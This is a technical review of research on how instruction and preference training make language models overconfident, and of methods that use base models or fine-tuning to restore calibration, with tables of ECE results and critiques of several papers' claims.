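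Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four options, but some of their figures are possible only if they scored just the chosen answer. For example, Gemma 3 4B, with 58% accuracy, could not have its reported Brier score of 0.416 if that score were averaged over four options. The comparison between columns still holds, but the ECEs are not on the same scale as GPT-4's 7.4.

The template matters more when the model writes its own answer. Huang and colleagues counted how many wrong answers had a confidence of at least 0.95 on 22,267 factual questions.

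| Model | Base | Aligned, plain prompt | Aligned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that changes to the model's parameters account for most of the increase. Their counts barely support this for Mistral, where 51% of the increase remained with the plain prompt, and don't support it for Qwen3-8B (34%) or Llama 3 8B (15%).

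Part of the template's effect may come from how confidence is measured. Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, the length correction described at the start. If a model gives a one-token name a probability of 0.4 and the name is the whole answer, the confidence is 0.40. If the name appears in a ten-token sentence whose other tokens each have a probability of 1, the confidence is 0.91. A chat template encourages full sentences, so it could raise this score without raising the probability of the name. MMLU answers are single letters, which are always one token, and this may be why the template had a smaller effect there.

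### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the six models directly about each MMLU option, using P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the ECE in points, averaged over the six models.

| Confidence | Base | Aligned, plain prompt | Aligned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 9.6 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
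| Stated percentage | 39.3 | 54.8 | 60.8 |
| Stated phrase | 34.0 | 45.3 | 50.1 |

Stated confidence was far worse calibrated than P(True) or the letter probabilities in the earlier test. This result is not directly comparable with Tian and colleagues' apparently opposite finding, because they asked about the model's best guess, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, three of which are always wrong. A model that always gave 80% confidence would be fairly well calibrated on its best guesses if 80% of them were right, but 55 points overconfident across all four options, since only 25% of those are right.

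The chat template also marks who wrote an answer. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that language models normally have no explicit way to distinguish their own text from someone else's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this information matters by placing the same proposed answer in either the assistant's message or the user's. When it was in the assistant's message, average confidence was 15.8 points higher measured by P(True), 18.1 points higher when stated as a percentage and 26.8 points higher when stated as a phrase. ECE rose by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points, respectively. They call this ownership bias.

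The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested, showed it too, with an ECE 7.7 to 11.3 points higher for answers in the assistant's message. Sycophancy, the tendency of aligned models to agree with the user, should have had the opposite effect and raised confidence in the user's answers.

Some of the difference may come from wording. For the stated percentage, the prompt asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. In the multiple-choice test, most of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen. A model could reasonably treat such an answer as evidence that it had earlier found a reason to choose it. Whatever the cause, a user who wants a more reliable confidence estimate can copy the model's answer into a new message and ask about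 it, although the result is still overconfident. When the answers came from the user, the six models' confidences in the four options added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on the method.

### Aligned models in 2026

Recent open models show the same pattern as earlier ones. Huang and colleagues compared five pairs of pre-trained and aligned models on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. They used the chat template for the aligned models and measured confidence with the geometric mean.

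| Model | Accuracy, base → aligned (%) | ECE, base → aligned (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3 → 41.6 | 9.7 → 37.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9 → 37.9 | 4.2 → 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 → 45.6 | 1.8 → 26.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7 → 47.6 | 1.7 → 26.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0 → 43.4 | 6.6 → 37.1 |

Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points, so ECE would have risen somewhat even if confidence had stayed the same. The rest of the increase, about 15 to 28 points, comes from higher confidence, including any effect of the longer answers.

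In 68.4% of the aligned models' confident mistakes, repeated sampling kept producing the same wrong name, so it did not expose the error. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for aligned ones. The 0.51 figure is much lower than the average Farquhar and colleagues found for earlier aligned models, so it may not hold for other models and questions.

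The aligned models that Xie and colleagues tested were less badly calibrated. Across seven tasks, the average ECE was 11.1 for GLM-4 9B, 11.6 for Qwen3 30B, 15.9 for Gemma 3 12B, 16.3 for Qwen3 4B and 25.6 for Gemma 3 4B. Xie and colleagues measured confidence using label probabilities for classification and a version of P(True) for free answers, so answer length could not directly inflate it. AUROC averaged between 0.749 and 0.810, so the models' confidence was still fairly informative. A single model's ECE can vary widely between tasks. GLM-4's was 1.6 on HellaSwag and 31.5 on TriviaQA.

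Models that reason at length need a different measure of confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* finds that on mathematics problems, the probabilities of individual tokens are often close to 1 and poorly calibrated. Patterns in those probabilities over the whole chain of reasoning give a more reliable estimate of confidence.

Much less is public about the leading commercial models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, so none includes before-and-after diagrams like those OpenAI published for GPT-4.

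Some evidence suggests that developers could avoid or reverse much of the damage. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in a base model's internal activity that corresponds to confidence. Adding this direction to the aligned version's activity changed its stated confidence in all three model families tested. Alignment had therefore not erased the direction, and the aligned model's stated confidence may simply not reflect what it represents internally. The experiment is better evidence that developers can control stated confidence than that alignment preserved the original information about correctness.

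Changing the training objective also helps. Huang and colleagues limited how far DPO could widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses, which cut Mistral-7B's confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on HotpotQA questions that require combining several facts. When the reward depended only on correctness, the model reached 61.7% accuracy with an ECE of 38. When the reward also depended on calibration, accuracy was 61.3% and ECE was 9. Reinforcement learning therefore need not make a model this overconfident. The benefit carried over only partly to other datasets, where the calibration reward reduced the average ECE from 48 to 20.

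## He et al. (2023): how alignment changes multiple-choice confidence, and how the base model can correct it

Alignment can raise a model's measured confidence on multiple-choice questions by making the model more likely to reply with an option letter at all, or by moving probability from the other letters to the most probable one. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separated these two effects and traced overconfidence mainly to the second. They also used the base model's probabilities to correct those of the aligned model, an idea that several later papers developed.

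### Base and aligned models compared

He and colleagues compared Llama and Llama 2 base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their aligned versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. Llama-2-Chat went through RLHF, but Vicuna's developers only fine-tuned Llama on user-shared conversations, so preference training cannot explain any overconfidence in Vicuna.

The seven tasks were MMLU, HellaSWAG, OpenbookQA, TruthfulQA, LogiQA, toxic comment detection (CivilComments) and IMDB film review classification. He et al. turned them into multiple-choice questions and asked them zero-shot and after five worked examples, or fewer where the texts were too long. They used two answer formats. In format "A", the letter should follow "Answer:". In format "(A)", the prompt supplies the opening bracket, so a letter is the natural next token.

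He and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the most likely option letter, computed over the whole vocabulary. They did not normalise it over the options, although Jiang and colleagues had done so with answer texts.

Every aligned model had a higher ECE than its base model, averaged over tasks and formats. The base models were best calibrated when they were large and had worked examples, and their ECE was much higher without examples. Examples had little effect on the aligned models' accuracy or ECE. Alignment improved accuracy less in larger models, and sometimes reduced it, but the difference in calibration remained.

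On individual tasks where a base model was underconfident zero-shot, however, its aligned version sometimes had the lower ECE. On HellaSWAG, the aligned models lost this advantage once the prompt included examples.

### Answer uncertainty and format uncertainty

He and colleagues explain the effect of examples by splitting the probability of a reply into two factors:

P(reply | question) = P(reply | question, format) × P(format | question).

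The first factor represents answer uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which option to choose. The second represents format uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what kind of reply to give, such as whether to start with a letter or with something like "Let's think step by step".

Suppose a base model has a 40% chance of replying with a letter, and when it does, it chooses B 70% of the time. Its measured confidence in B is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If 70% of such answers are right, the model looks underconfident by 42 percentage points, although the way it divides probability among the options is perfectly calibrated. The next table compares this case with two others, all using invented numbers.

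| Model and prompt | Chance of a letter | Chance of B, given a letter | Measured confidence | Gap from 70% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.28 | −42 |
| Base, five examples | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.69 | −1 |
| Aligned, with or without examples | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | +23 |

On MMLU with format "A" and no examples, the base models gave the option letters little total probability and were underconfident. Five examples raised that total, and ECE fell sharply. Format "(A)" had a similar effect even without examples, because the bracket in the prompt already sets much of the answer's format. The aligned models were overconfident in both formats. Examples changed how likely they were to reply with a letter but did little for their calibration.

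Part of the base models' zero-shot error therefore comes from how confidence is defined. Dividing 0.28 by 0.40, the total probability of all the letters, would recover 0.70 without any examples. The same division would hardly help an aligned model that already gives the letters nearly all its probability.

The explanation also assumes, as He and colleagues state, that a base model's answer uncertainty is well calibrated once the format is settled. This held best for Llama 2 70B and less well for smaller models. He and colleagues further assume that examples barely affect the choice among options, which is only roughly true, because examples changed the base models' accuracy more than the aligned models'. This second assumption also doesn't account for the earlier result on CB, where a single example made LLaMA-30B's calibration much worse.

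In an appendix, He and colleagues put the questions into a chat format. In that format, examples did improve the aligned models' calibration, but only to the level those models had already reached with a plain prompt. The models remained overconfident, which agrees with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' later finding that the chat template is not the main cause of overconfidence.

### Confidence at each stage of alignment

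OpenAI's GPT-4 comparison did not show at which stage of alignment calibration gets worse. To find out, He and colleagues tested two public series of models on MMLU, without examples in the prompt and with the "(A)" answer format. AlpacaFarm starts from Llama 7B and applies supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with PPO. Zephyr starts from Mistral 7B and applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO.

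Confidence rose at both stages of alignment in the AlpacaFarm series, but in the Zephyr series it stayed the same during supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply with DPO. The supervised version of Mistral was the only aligned model in the study that kept its base model's calibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues later saw the same pattern in free-form answers from Mistral models. None of this training targeted MMLU's subjects, so the added confidence did not reflect much new knowledge of them.

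The two series differ in base model, data and preference method, so we cannot tell from them why supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration in only one. The data are a plausible reason. Language models wrote the instructions in both AlpacaFarm and Alpaca, and Alpaca harmed calibration most in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. But Zephyr's supervised data, a set of dialogues called UltraChat, were also machine-written, so that alone cannot explain the difference.

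Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, report results for a third series, Tulu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1 8B. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, ECE was 14.9 after supervised fine-tuning and 25.1 after DPO. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, left it at 25.2. DPO clearly worsened calibration here, but the model was already poorly calibrated before any preference training. Vicuna, which had no preference training, was also overconfident.

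### Training only the format or only the choice

He and colleagues then ran controlled experiments to test which kind of uncertainty matters. They trained Llama 7B with LoRA for only 500 steps on an artificial task in which the question names an English word and the model must pick the option that corresponds to it. The base model got 70.3% of these questions right. After training, they measured calibration on MMLU.

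In supervised fine-tuning, He et al. varied which tokens counted towards the loss. One run trained only on the opening bracket, which marks the format, another only on the option letter, and a third on both. For DPO, they used pairs of responses that differed in format, such as "(A)" against "It's (A)", in the option chosen, or in both.

| Training | Accuracy on the artificial task (%) | Effect on MMLU |
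|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | – |
| Supervised, format only | 63.5 | Calibration kept |
| Supervised, choice only | 100.0 | Overconfident |
| Supervised, both | 100.0 | Overconfident |
| DPO, format only | 95.8 | Calibration kept |
| DPO, choice only | 100.0 | Most overconfident |
| DPO, both | 99.95 | Overconfident |

Both format-only runs made a bracketed reply more likely and left accuracy, confidence and ECE on MMLU close to those of the base model with worked examples. Every run that trained the model's choice of option caused overconfidence. He and colleagues conclude that alignment causes overconfidence mainly by changing answer uncertainty, and that current methods change answer and format uncertainty together without control.

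Supervised training on the artificial task harmed calibration on MMLU even though cross-entropy is a proper loss. Every question in the artificial task has an obvious answer, so a confidence close to 1 is correct there. But this high confidence carried over to MMLU, whose questions are much harder. A proper loss doesn't prevent this, because it rewards true probabilities only on the training questions.

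The format-only DPO run is harder to interpret. Both responses in each pair contained the same option, yet accuracy on the artificial task rose by 25 points. The training must have changed how the model chose among options, but the model remained calibrated on MMLU, so a change in answer uncertainty does not always harm calibration. Perhaps training does harm when it rewards certainty about a particular letter, which this run did not do directly.

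The experiments use one small base model, one artificial task and multiple-choice tests. He and colleagues call them a proof of concept, since nobody knows how to separate format tokens from answer tokens in an open-ended answer. The results show that training on an easy choice can be enough to cause overconfidence elsewhere, but not that this happened in Llama-2-Chat, whose training data consisted of dialogue.

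### Fitting a temperature to the base model

If a base model's uncertainty about its answers is calibrated, that uncertainty can serve as a reference for the aligned model. Ordinary temperature scaling is unreliable when only a few labelled questions are available.

He and colleagues instead chose the T that brings the aligned model's probabilities closest to the base model's:

minimise over T: Σ D(base probabilities ‖ aligned probabilities at temperature T),

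where the sum runs over the questions and D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(k) log[p(k)/q(k)] is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. This amounts to cross-entropy with the base model's probabilities in place of the correct labels. A label shows only which option is right, while the base model's probabilities also indicate how doubtful the question is, so a few questions go further.

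They tested this on Llama-2-Chat 70B with five questions per task. They put the five questions in every possible order, which gives 120 prompts, and used only the prediction for the last question in each prompt, which the base model answered after seeing four worked examples. The fitted temperatures ranged from 1.25 on OpenbookQA to 3.62 on CivilComments. A single temperature for all tasks, such as the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used, is therefore a compromise.

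For MMLU, He and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of the 57 subjects, and the table gives the average result across subjects. The density method uses the labelled questions to estimate how often answers with similar confidence were right.

| Correction of Llama-2-Chat 70B | Average ECE over MMLU subjects |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4 |
| Density method, five labelled questions | 23.2 |
| Temperature fitted to the labels of five questions | 15.0 |
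| Fixed temperature of 2.5 | 11.2 |
| Temperature fitted to the base model | 9.6 |

Correcting with the base model gave the lowest average ECE, but the improvement over the fixed temperature was small, and ECE was lower in only 36 of the 57 subjects. In eight subjects, the correction was worse than none. In high-school biology, for example, it raised ECE from 8.6 to 19.0. Some of the remaining error is noise, since a subject with 100 questions has only about ten in each bin.

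The method was the only one that lowered ECE on all seven tasks. It needs access to the base model, and it can be no more reliable than that model's calibration on the task.

### Why disagreements mislead the fit

Luo and colleagues developed this approach for unlabelled questions, which are far easier to collect. They found that matching the aligned model's confidence to the base model's on every question often made the aligned model underconfident, and traced this to questions on which the two models choose different options.

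Suppose a calibrated base model is right 60% of the time and its aligned version is right 70% of the time. If the aligned model is assigned the base model's confidence on every question, its average confidence will be 60%, which is 10 points too low. The base model's confidence estimates the chance that the base model's answer is right, so when the aligned model gives a different answer, it is a poor guide to whether that answer is right.

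Disagreements between the models also distort the temperature. Suppose the base model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, and the aligned model, with logits of 4, 3, 0 and 0, chooses A. Temperature scaling cannot change the order of the options, so it cannot make C the most likely. The closest it can get to the base model is to give all four options the same probability, which requires an infinite temperature. Even a few such questions pull a shared temperature upwards.

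Luo and colleagues go too far when they state as a theorem that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the aligned model's choice less than an equal share of the probability (0.25 with four options). With the same logits and base probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.05, the best temperature is about 2.5, because the base model's top choice is the aligned model's second choice. Their proof assumes that the fit keeps improving as T rises, which is false here. The disagreement still raises the temperature in both examples, so their practical point holds.

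Their remedy, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), fits T only on questions where both models choose the same option. The next table gives ECE in points. The MMLU figures are averages over subjects, so noise keeps them all fairly high. MathQA contains math word problems.

| Aligned model and test | No correction | DACA | Temperature fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, MMLU | 23.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
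| Yi-1.5 34B, MMLU | 16.2 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, MMLU | 12.9 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, MedMCQA | 19.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MedMCQA | 21.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, MathQA | 15.2 | 7.5 | 3.0 |

DACA did about as well without labels as ordinary temperature scaling did with them. The clear exception is Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised in mathematics. The MMLU comparison slightly favours DACA, because temperature scaling has few labelled questions to fit on in each subject. More generally, a temperature that suits the questions on which two models agree may not suit the rest, because those questions tend to be easier and agreement is itself a sign that the answer is right.

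The reference can be a different model's base model. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so Luo and colleagues used three small open base models to correct GPT-4o on MedMCQA. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2 to 8.0 with Llama 3 8B, 7.8 with Qwen2.5 7B and 7.0 with Gemma 3 12B. The better calibrated the small model was, the lower GPT-4o's final ECE. A much weaker reference can work because the method needs it only for a sound estimate of how doubtful an answer is when both models choose it.

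Luo and colleagues also report that correction raises accuracy among answers whose confidence exceeds a chosen threshold. This is expected when a temperature above 1 lowers confidence, since fewer answers then pass the threshold. The gain in accuracy does not show that the corrected confidence ranks answers better.

### Using the disagreements

DACA discards every question on which the models disagree. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way to use these questions. The method was first called Dual-Align and was renamed DiCal in a later version of the paper.

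They first converted the models' internal state after each layer of processing into provisional probabilities for the answer options. For Llama 3.1 8B and its aligned version on MMLU, these probabilities were similar in the early layers. Where the two models gave the same final answer, the probabilities stayed similar, and the main difference was that the aligned model ended with higher confidence. Where the answers differed, the probabilities moved apart abruptly at one intermediate layer.

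Dual-Align still fits a single temperature, but its loss has two parts. One is the KL divergence from the base model's final probabilities, as in DACA. The other compares how the chosen option's logit changes in the two models from the layer where they split to the last layer. For each model, the method applies a softmax to these logits across the layers and computes the entropy of the resulting weights. It then penalises any difference between the two entropies. This second part counts more when the jump at the split is larger.

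Under the paper's formula, low entropy indicates that the logit rises steeply in the late layers, often to a large final value. The paper interprets low entropy as a sign that a model commits early and then holds the same level of confidence, but a constant logit gives the highest entropy. If the logit is 10 in each of three layers, the weights are equal and the entropy is 1.10, its maximum. If the logit climbs from 2 to 4 to 10, nearly all the weight falls on the last layer and the entropy is about 0.02. The link between low entropy and a large final logit could be why the method works, since matching the base model's higher entropy requires a higher temperature.

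| Aligned model, MMLU | No correction | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The improvement over DACA is large for these three models but small for others. ECE fell only from 10.3 to 9.4 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 11.0 to 9.2 for Qwen2.5 32B. For Llama 3.1 8B, most of the reduction came from the second part of the loss, which gave an ECE of 6.1 on its own, compared with 10.3 for the first part alone. Finding the split separately for each question seems less important. A fixed starting point three quarters of the way through the layers gave an ECE of 2.8, compared with 2.4 for the full method in the same test, and results varied by about half a point between runs.

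### Base models as a reference beyond multiple choice

Luo and colleagues extended DACA to free-form answers by having both models judge an answer with P(True). On TruthfulQA, this cut the ECE of the aligned Qwen2.5 32B from 31.0 to 5.2. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model more directly. It feeds the aligned model's answer to the base model and uses the average probability the base model gives that answer as the confidence.

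This does not work everywhere. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested five Qwen3 reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions. For every model and dataset, confidence taken from the matching base model did worse than confidence measured as the share of sampled answers that agree. One possible reason is that after a long, fluent chain of reasoning, a base model assigns a high probability to the conclusion whether or not it is right.

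### Retraining the aligned model

Temperature scaling does not change the model's answers. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, changed the aligned model itself, using labelled questions and no base model. They attribute its overconfidence to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, preference training tends to give that response far more than 70% of the probability the two share. They argue that the same effect carries over to option letters, so that the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

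In calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), they trained four aligned models on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, using cross-entropy on the correct letter. A second version, regularised CFT, also trains the model to predict the text of the questions and adds a penalty that groups answers by confidence and pulls each group's confidence towards its accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent, then ECE in points, on 2,000 other questions from the same sources.

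| Model | Aligned | Temperature scaling | CFT | Regularised CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 62.3 / 19.5 | 62.3 / 11.3 | 64.1 / 2.4 | 83.4 / 9.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 43.4 / 14.2 | 43.4 / 6.0 | 44.8 / 3.8 | 60.2 / 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62.1 / 15.6 | 62.1 / 6.7 | 66.1 / 5.4 | 85.1 / 9.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3 / 20.1 | 63.3 / 8.0 | 65.1 / 6.5 | 83.0 / 9.8 |

CFT had the lowest ECE for all four models and slightly raised accuracy. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that supervised training on the tested tasks repairs calibration. But when Xiao and colleagues scored every option instead of only the chosen one, temperature scaling had lower error than CFT for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, science questions from outside the training data, CFT was clearly better for OLMo and Mistral, about equal for Tulu and worse for Vicuna. CFT did little harm to the models' general replies. GPT-4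 preferred the retrained models' replies to those of the original aligned models in 46% to 62% of comparisons.

Regularised CFT raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points, which is surprising for a training set of 3,000 questions. On ARC-Challenge, the same models did about as well as those trained with plain CFT. The gain is therefore specific to the three sources, and some test questions may closely resemble training questions.

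Xiao and colleagues explain the higher ECE of these more accurate models with a theory of two regimes. They define a critical accuracy, the highest that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Below it, in the calibratable regime, training can restore calibration without lowering accuracy. Above it, in the non-calibratable regime, some calibration error is unavoidable. They place ordinary aligned models in the first regime and those trained with regularised CFT in the second.

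The theory has a weakness, because a model of any accuracy can reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to that accuracy. If a model can represent any set of probabilities, as the theorems assume, then the critical accuracy is the highest accuracy possible, so no model can exceed it. A limit could still exist for a particular network and training method, but Xiao and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to determine it for a given architecture.

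Their own tests show a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but the penalty handles it poorly. Without the penalty, Tulu reached 89.6% accuracy with an ECE of 8.8. At the strength they recommend, accuracy fell to 83.4% and ECE was 9.0. OLMo and Mistral also lost accuracy with almost no change in ECE. Only Vicuna became better calibrated, and its accuracy dropped from 83.2% to 60.2%. A stronger penalty reduced Tulu's ECE to 1.8, but accuracy fell to 43.7%. When labelled questions are available, plain CFT or a fitted temperature is the safer choice. Without labels, the base model is still a useful reference for multiple-choice questions if it is calibrated on them.

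## Why base models can be calibrated on the meaning of their answers

A base model is a good reference for an aligned one only if it is calibrated itself. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so it is not obvious why its confidence in an answer should match how often such answers are right. In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple proposed an explanation, which is only partly proved, and tested it on free-form answers. They found that base models, including small ones, are calibrated on the meaning of their answers when they answer directly.

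### Semantic confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues gave the model five worked examples before each question, then sampled 50 answers at temperature 1. They grouped the answers by meaning and took the largest group as the model's answer. Semantic confidence is that group's share of the samples.

Suppose we sample 50 answers to the question "What is the capital of France?", and 35 name Paris, 10 name Rome and 5 name Berlin. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's answer is then Paris, with a semantic confidence of 35/50, or 0.70.

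The researchers grouped answers to mathematics problems by their final number or expression. For trivia, they used an aligned model, Qwen3-14B, to judge whether two answers agreed. Semantic entropy relies on similar groups, but semantic confidence is a probability, so researchers can compare it directly with the share of correct answers.

Chance inflates the share of the most common answer less with 50 samples than with the ten that Tian and colleagues drew. A model evenly split between two answers would get an average confidence of 0.56 with 50 samples and 0.62 with ten.

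### How miscalibration raises the loss

Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, but no real model reaches that minimum. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that a predictor can be close to calibrated without reaching it. This happens if and only if no simple adjustment of the predictor's outputs would lower a proper loss by much. Nakkiran and colleagues extended this idea to generated text.

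Suppose a model answers a set of questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, but only 60% of the answers are right. One could reduce its loss by scaling down the probabilities of all strings in the largest group until they total 60%, and scaling up those of all other strings to compensate. The part of the loss that depends on the group would fall from 0.696 to 0.673 per question. The rest of the loss would stay the same, because the different wordings of an answer keep their relative probabilities.

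More generally, let c be the model's semantic confidence on a question. An adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by e^τ(c), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The function τ sets the size of the change at each level of confidence. In the example, τ(0.7) is −0.44, which means multiplying by 0.64. The theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated on its most common answers if and only if

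E[−log p(y | x)] ≤ E[−log p_τ(y | x)] for every function τ,

where x is the question, y is the reference answer, p is the model and p_τ is the adjusted model. In words, a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its own confidence would lower its loss.

The proof uses the slope of the loss with respect to the adjustment τ(c). At τ(c) = 0, the slope for questions with confidence c equals c minus the accuracy on those questions. In the example, the slope is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so lowering τ(0.7) slightly below zero reduces the loss. When confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero, and because the loss is convex in τ(c), no adjustment of any size can reduce it.

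Small calibration errors add very little to the loss. If 68% of the answers had been right instead of 60%, correcting the confidence would have lowered the loss by only 0.001 instead of 0.023. Training therefore does much less to correct small calibration errors than large ones, and this argument is no reason to expect perfect calibration.

### What a model must predict before it writes

The theorem does not show that a trained model will meet its condition, so Nakkiran and colleagues also assume that pre-training leaves no easily learned adjustment that would lower the loss. Whether the model meets the condition then depends on how easily a model that writes one token at a time can learn the adjustments that would lower its loss.

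Suppose a model names Paris in 70% of its answers and Rome in the other 30%. An answer can begin with "Paris", "Rome" or "It's", and the chance of naming Paris after "It's" is also 70%. To lower its confidence in Paris to 60%, the model must multiply the probability of starting with "Paris" by 0.86 and the probability of starting with "Rome" by 1.33. It should leave the probability of starting with "It's" unchanged and make the same correction at the next token. To do this, the model needs an estimate, before the first token, of how likely it is to name Paris, and it must update that estimate after each token.

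The researchers prove that, given these two pieces of information, a small calculation can turn the original token probabilities into the adjusted ones. They conclude that a base model should be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it doesn't know which answer is right.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss | Proved |
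| Pre-training removes such adjustments if they are easy to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a similar but weaker claim |
| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Conjectured; the proof shows that they are easy to compute, not that training finds them |

The argument also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. Strictly, the theorem concerns the loss on the test questions themselves, but models are not pre-trained only on trivia. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training data are so broad that a model may behave as if it had trained on each test. They make an exception for TruthfulQA, whose questions draw on common misconceptions, and would not be surprised by poor calibration there. The exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since one could blame any bad result on unfamiliar questions.

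The explanation covers only the most common answer. A model would have to learn far more adjustments to calibrate the probabilities of all the groups at once, and the researchers do not expect pre-training to achieve that.

### Base models answering directly

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but that preference training and long reasoning may each make them miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The four datasets were TriviaQA, SimpleQA (difficult factual questions), GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics). The models answered in a word or phrase, or in a full sentence. On the mathematics questions, they also answered after chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out their steps first.

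They measured calibration with SmoothECE, which replaces the bins of ordinary ECE with a sliding average. They report the results in charts, so the pattern is clearer than the exact size of the errors. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, on mathematics as well as trivia. They were about as well calibrated when answering in a sentence as in a phrase, although a sentence allows many more wordings. This supports the claim that calibration depends on whether a model can predict the meaning of its answer, rather than the exact words.

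Tan and colleagues compared base and aligned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 on TriviaQA and found that the base model was better calibrated in all three families. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, so their result is some independent evidence that base and aligned models differ in calibration, but it does not test semantic calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest why base models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care more about how many mistakes the model makes, and often continue after the held-out loss has started to rise, as in the training run Guo and colleagues described. This explanation also fits language models fine-tuned on a task, which became overconfident when Chen and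 colleagues trained them for a long time.

### After instruction and preference training

Many of the aligned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The theory does not predict this, but its reason for expecting calibration no longer applies when a model is trained to maximise a reward. Cross-entropy is then no longer the objective, so training may leave some ways of lowering it unused.

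Supervised fine-tuning still uses cross-entropy, so it should harm calibration less than DPO does. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, and only the one with added DPO was significantly miscalibrated. An earlier study by He and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities of multiple-choice letters, so the pattern does not depend on the format of the answer.

It does not hold for every model. Tan and colleagues tested OLMo 2 after several stages of alignment and found that every kind of training worsened its calibration. This is consistent with the theory, because cross-entropy favours calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and instruction data may look nothing like trivia. Nakkiran and colleagues first wrote that "RL instruction-tuning" breaks calibration, but broadened this to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the abstract of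 their ICLR 2026 version.

Reinforcement learning does not always have the same effect, either. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, measured the probabilities of option letters in base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one letter in most model families, with Mistral as an exception. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral also concentrated nearly all the probability on one letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out and were calibrated about as well as their base models, or better.

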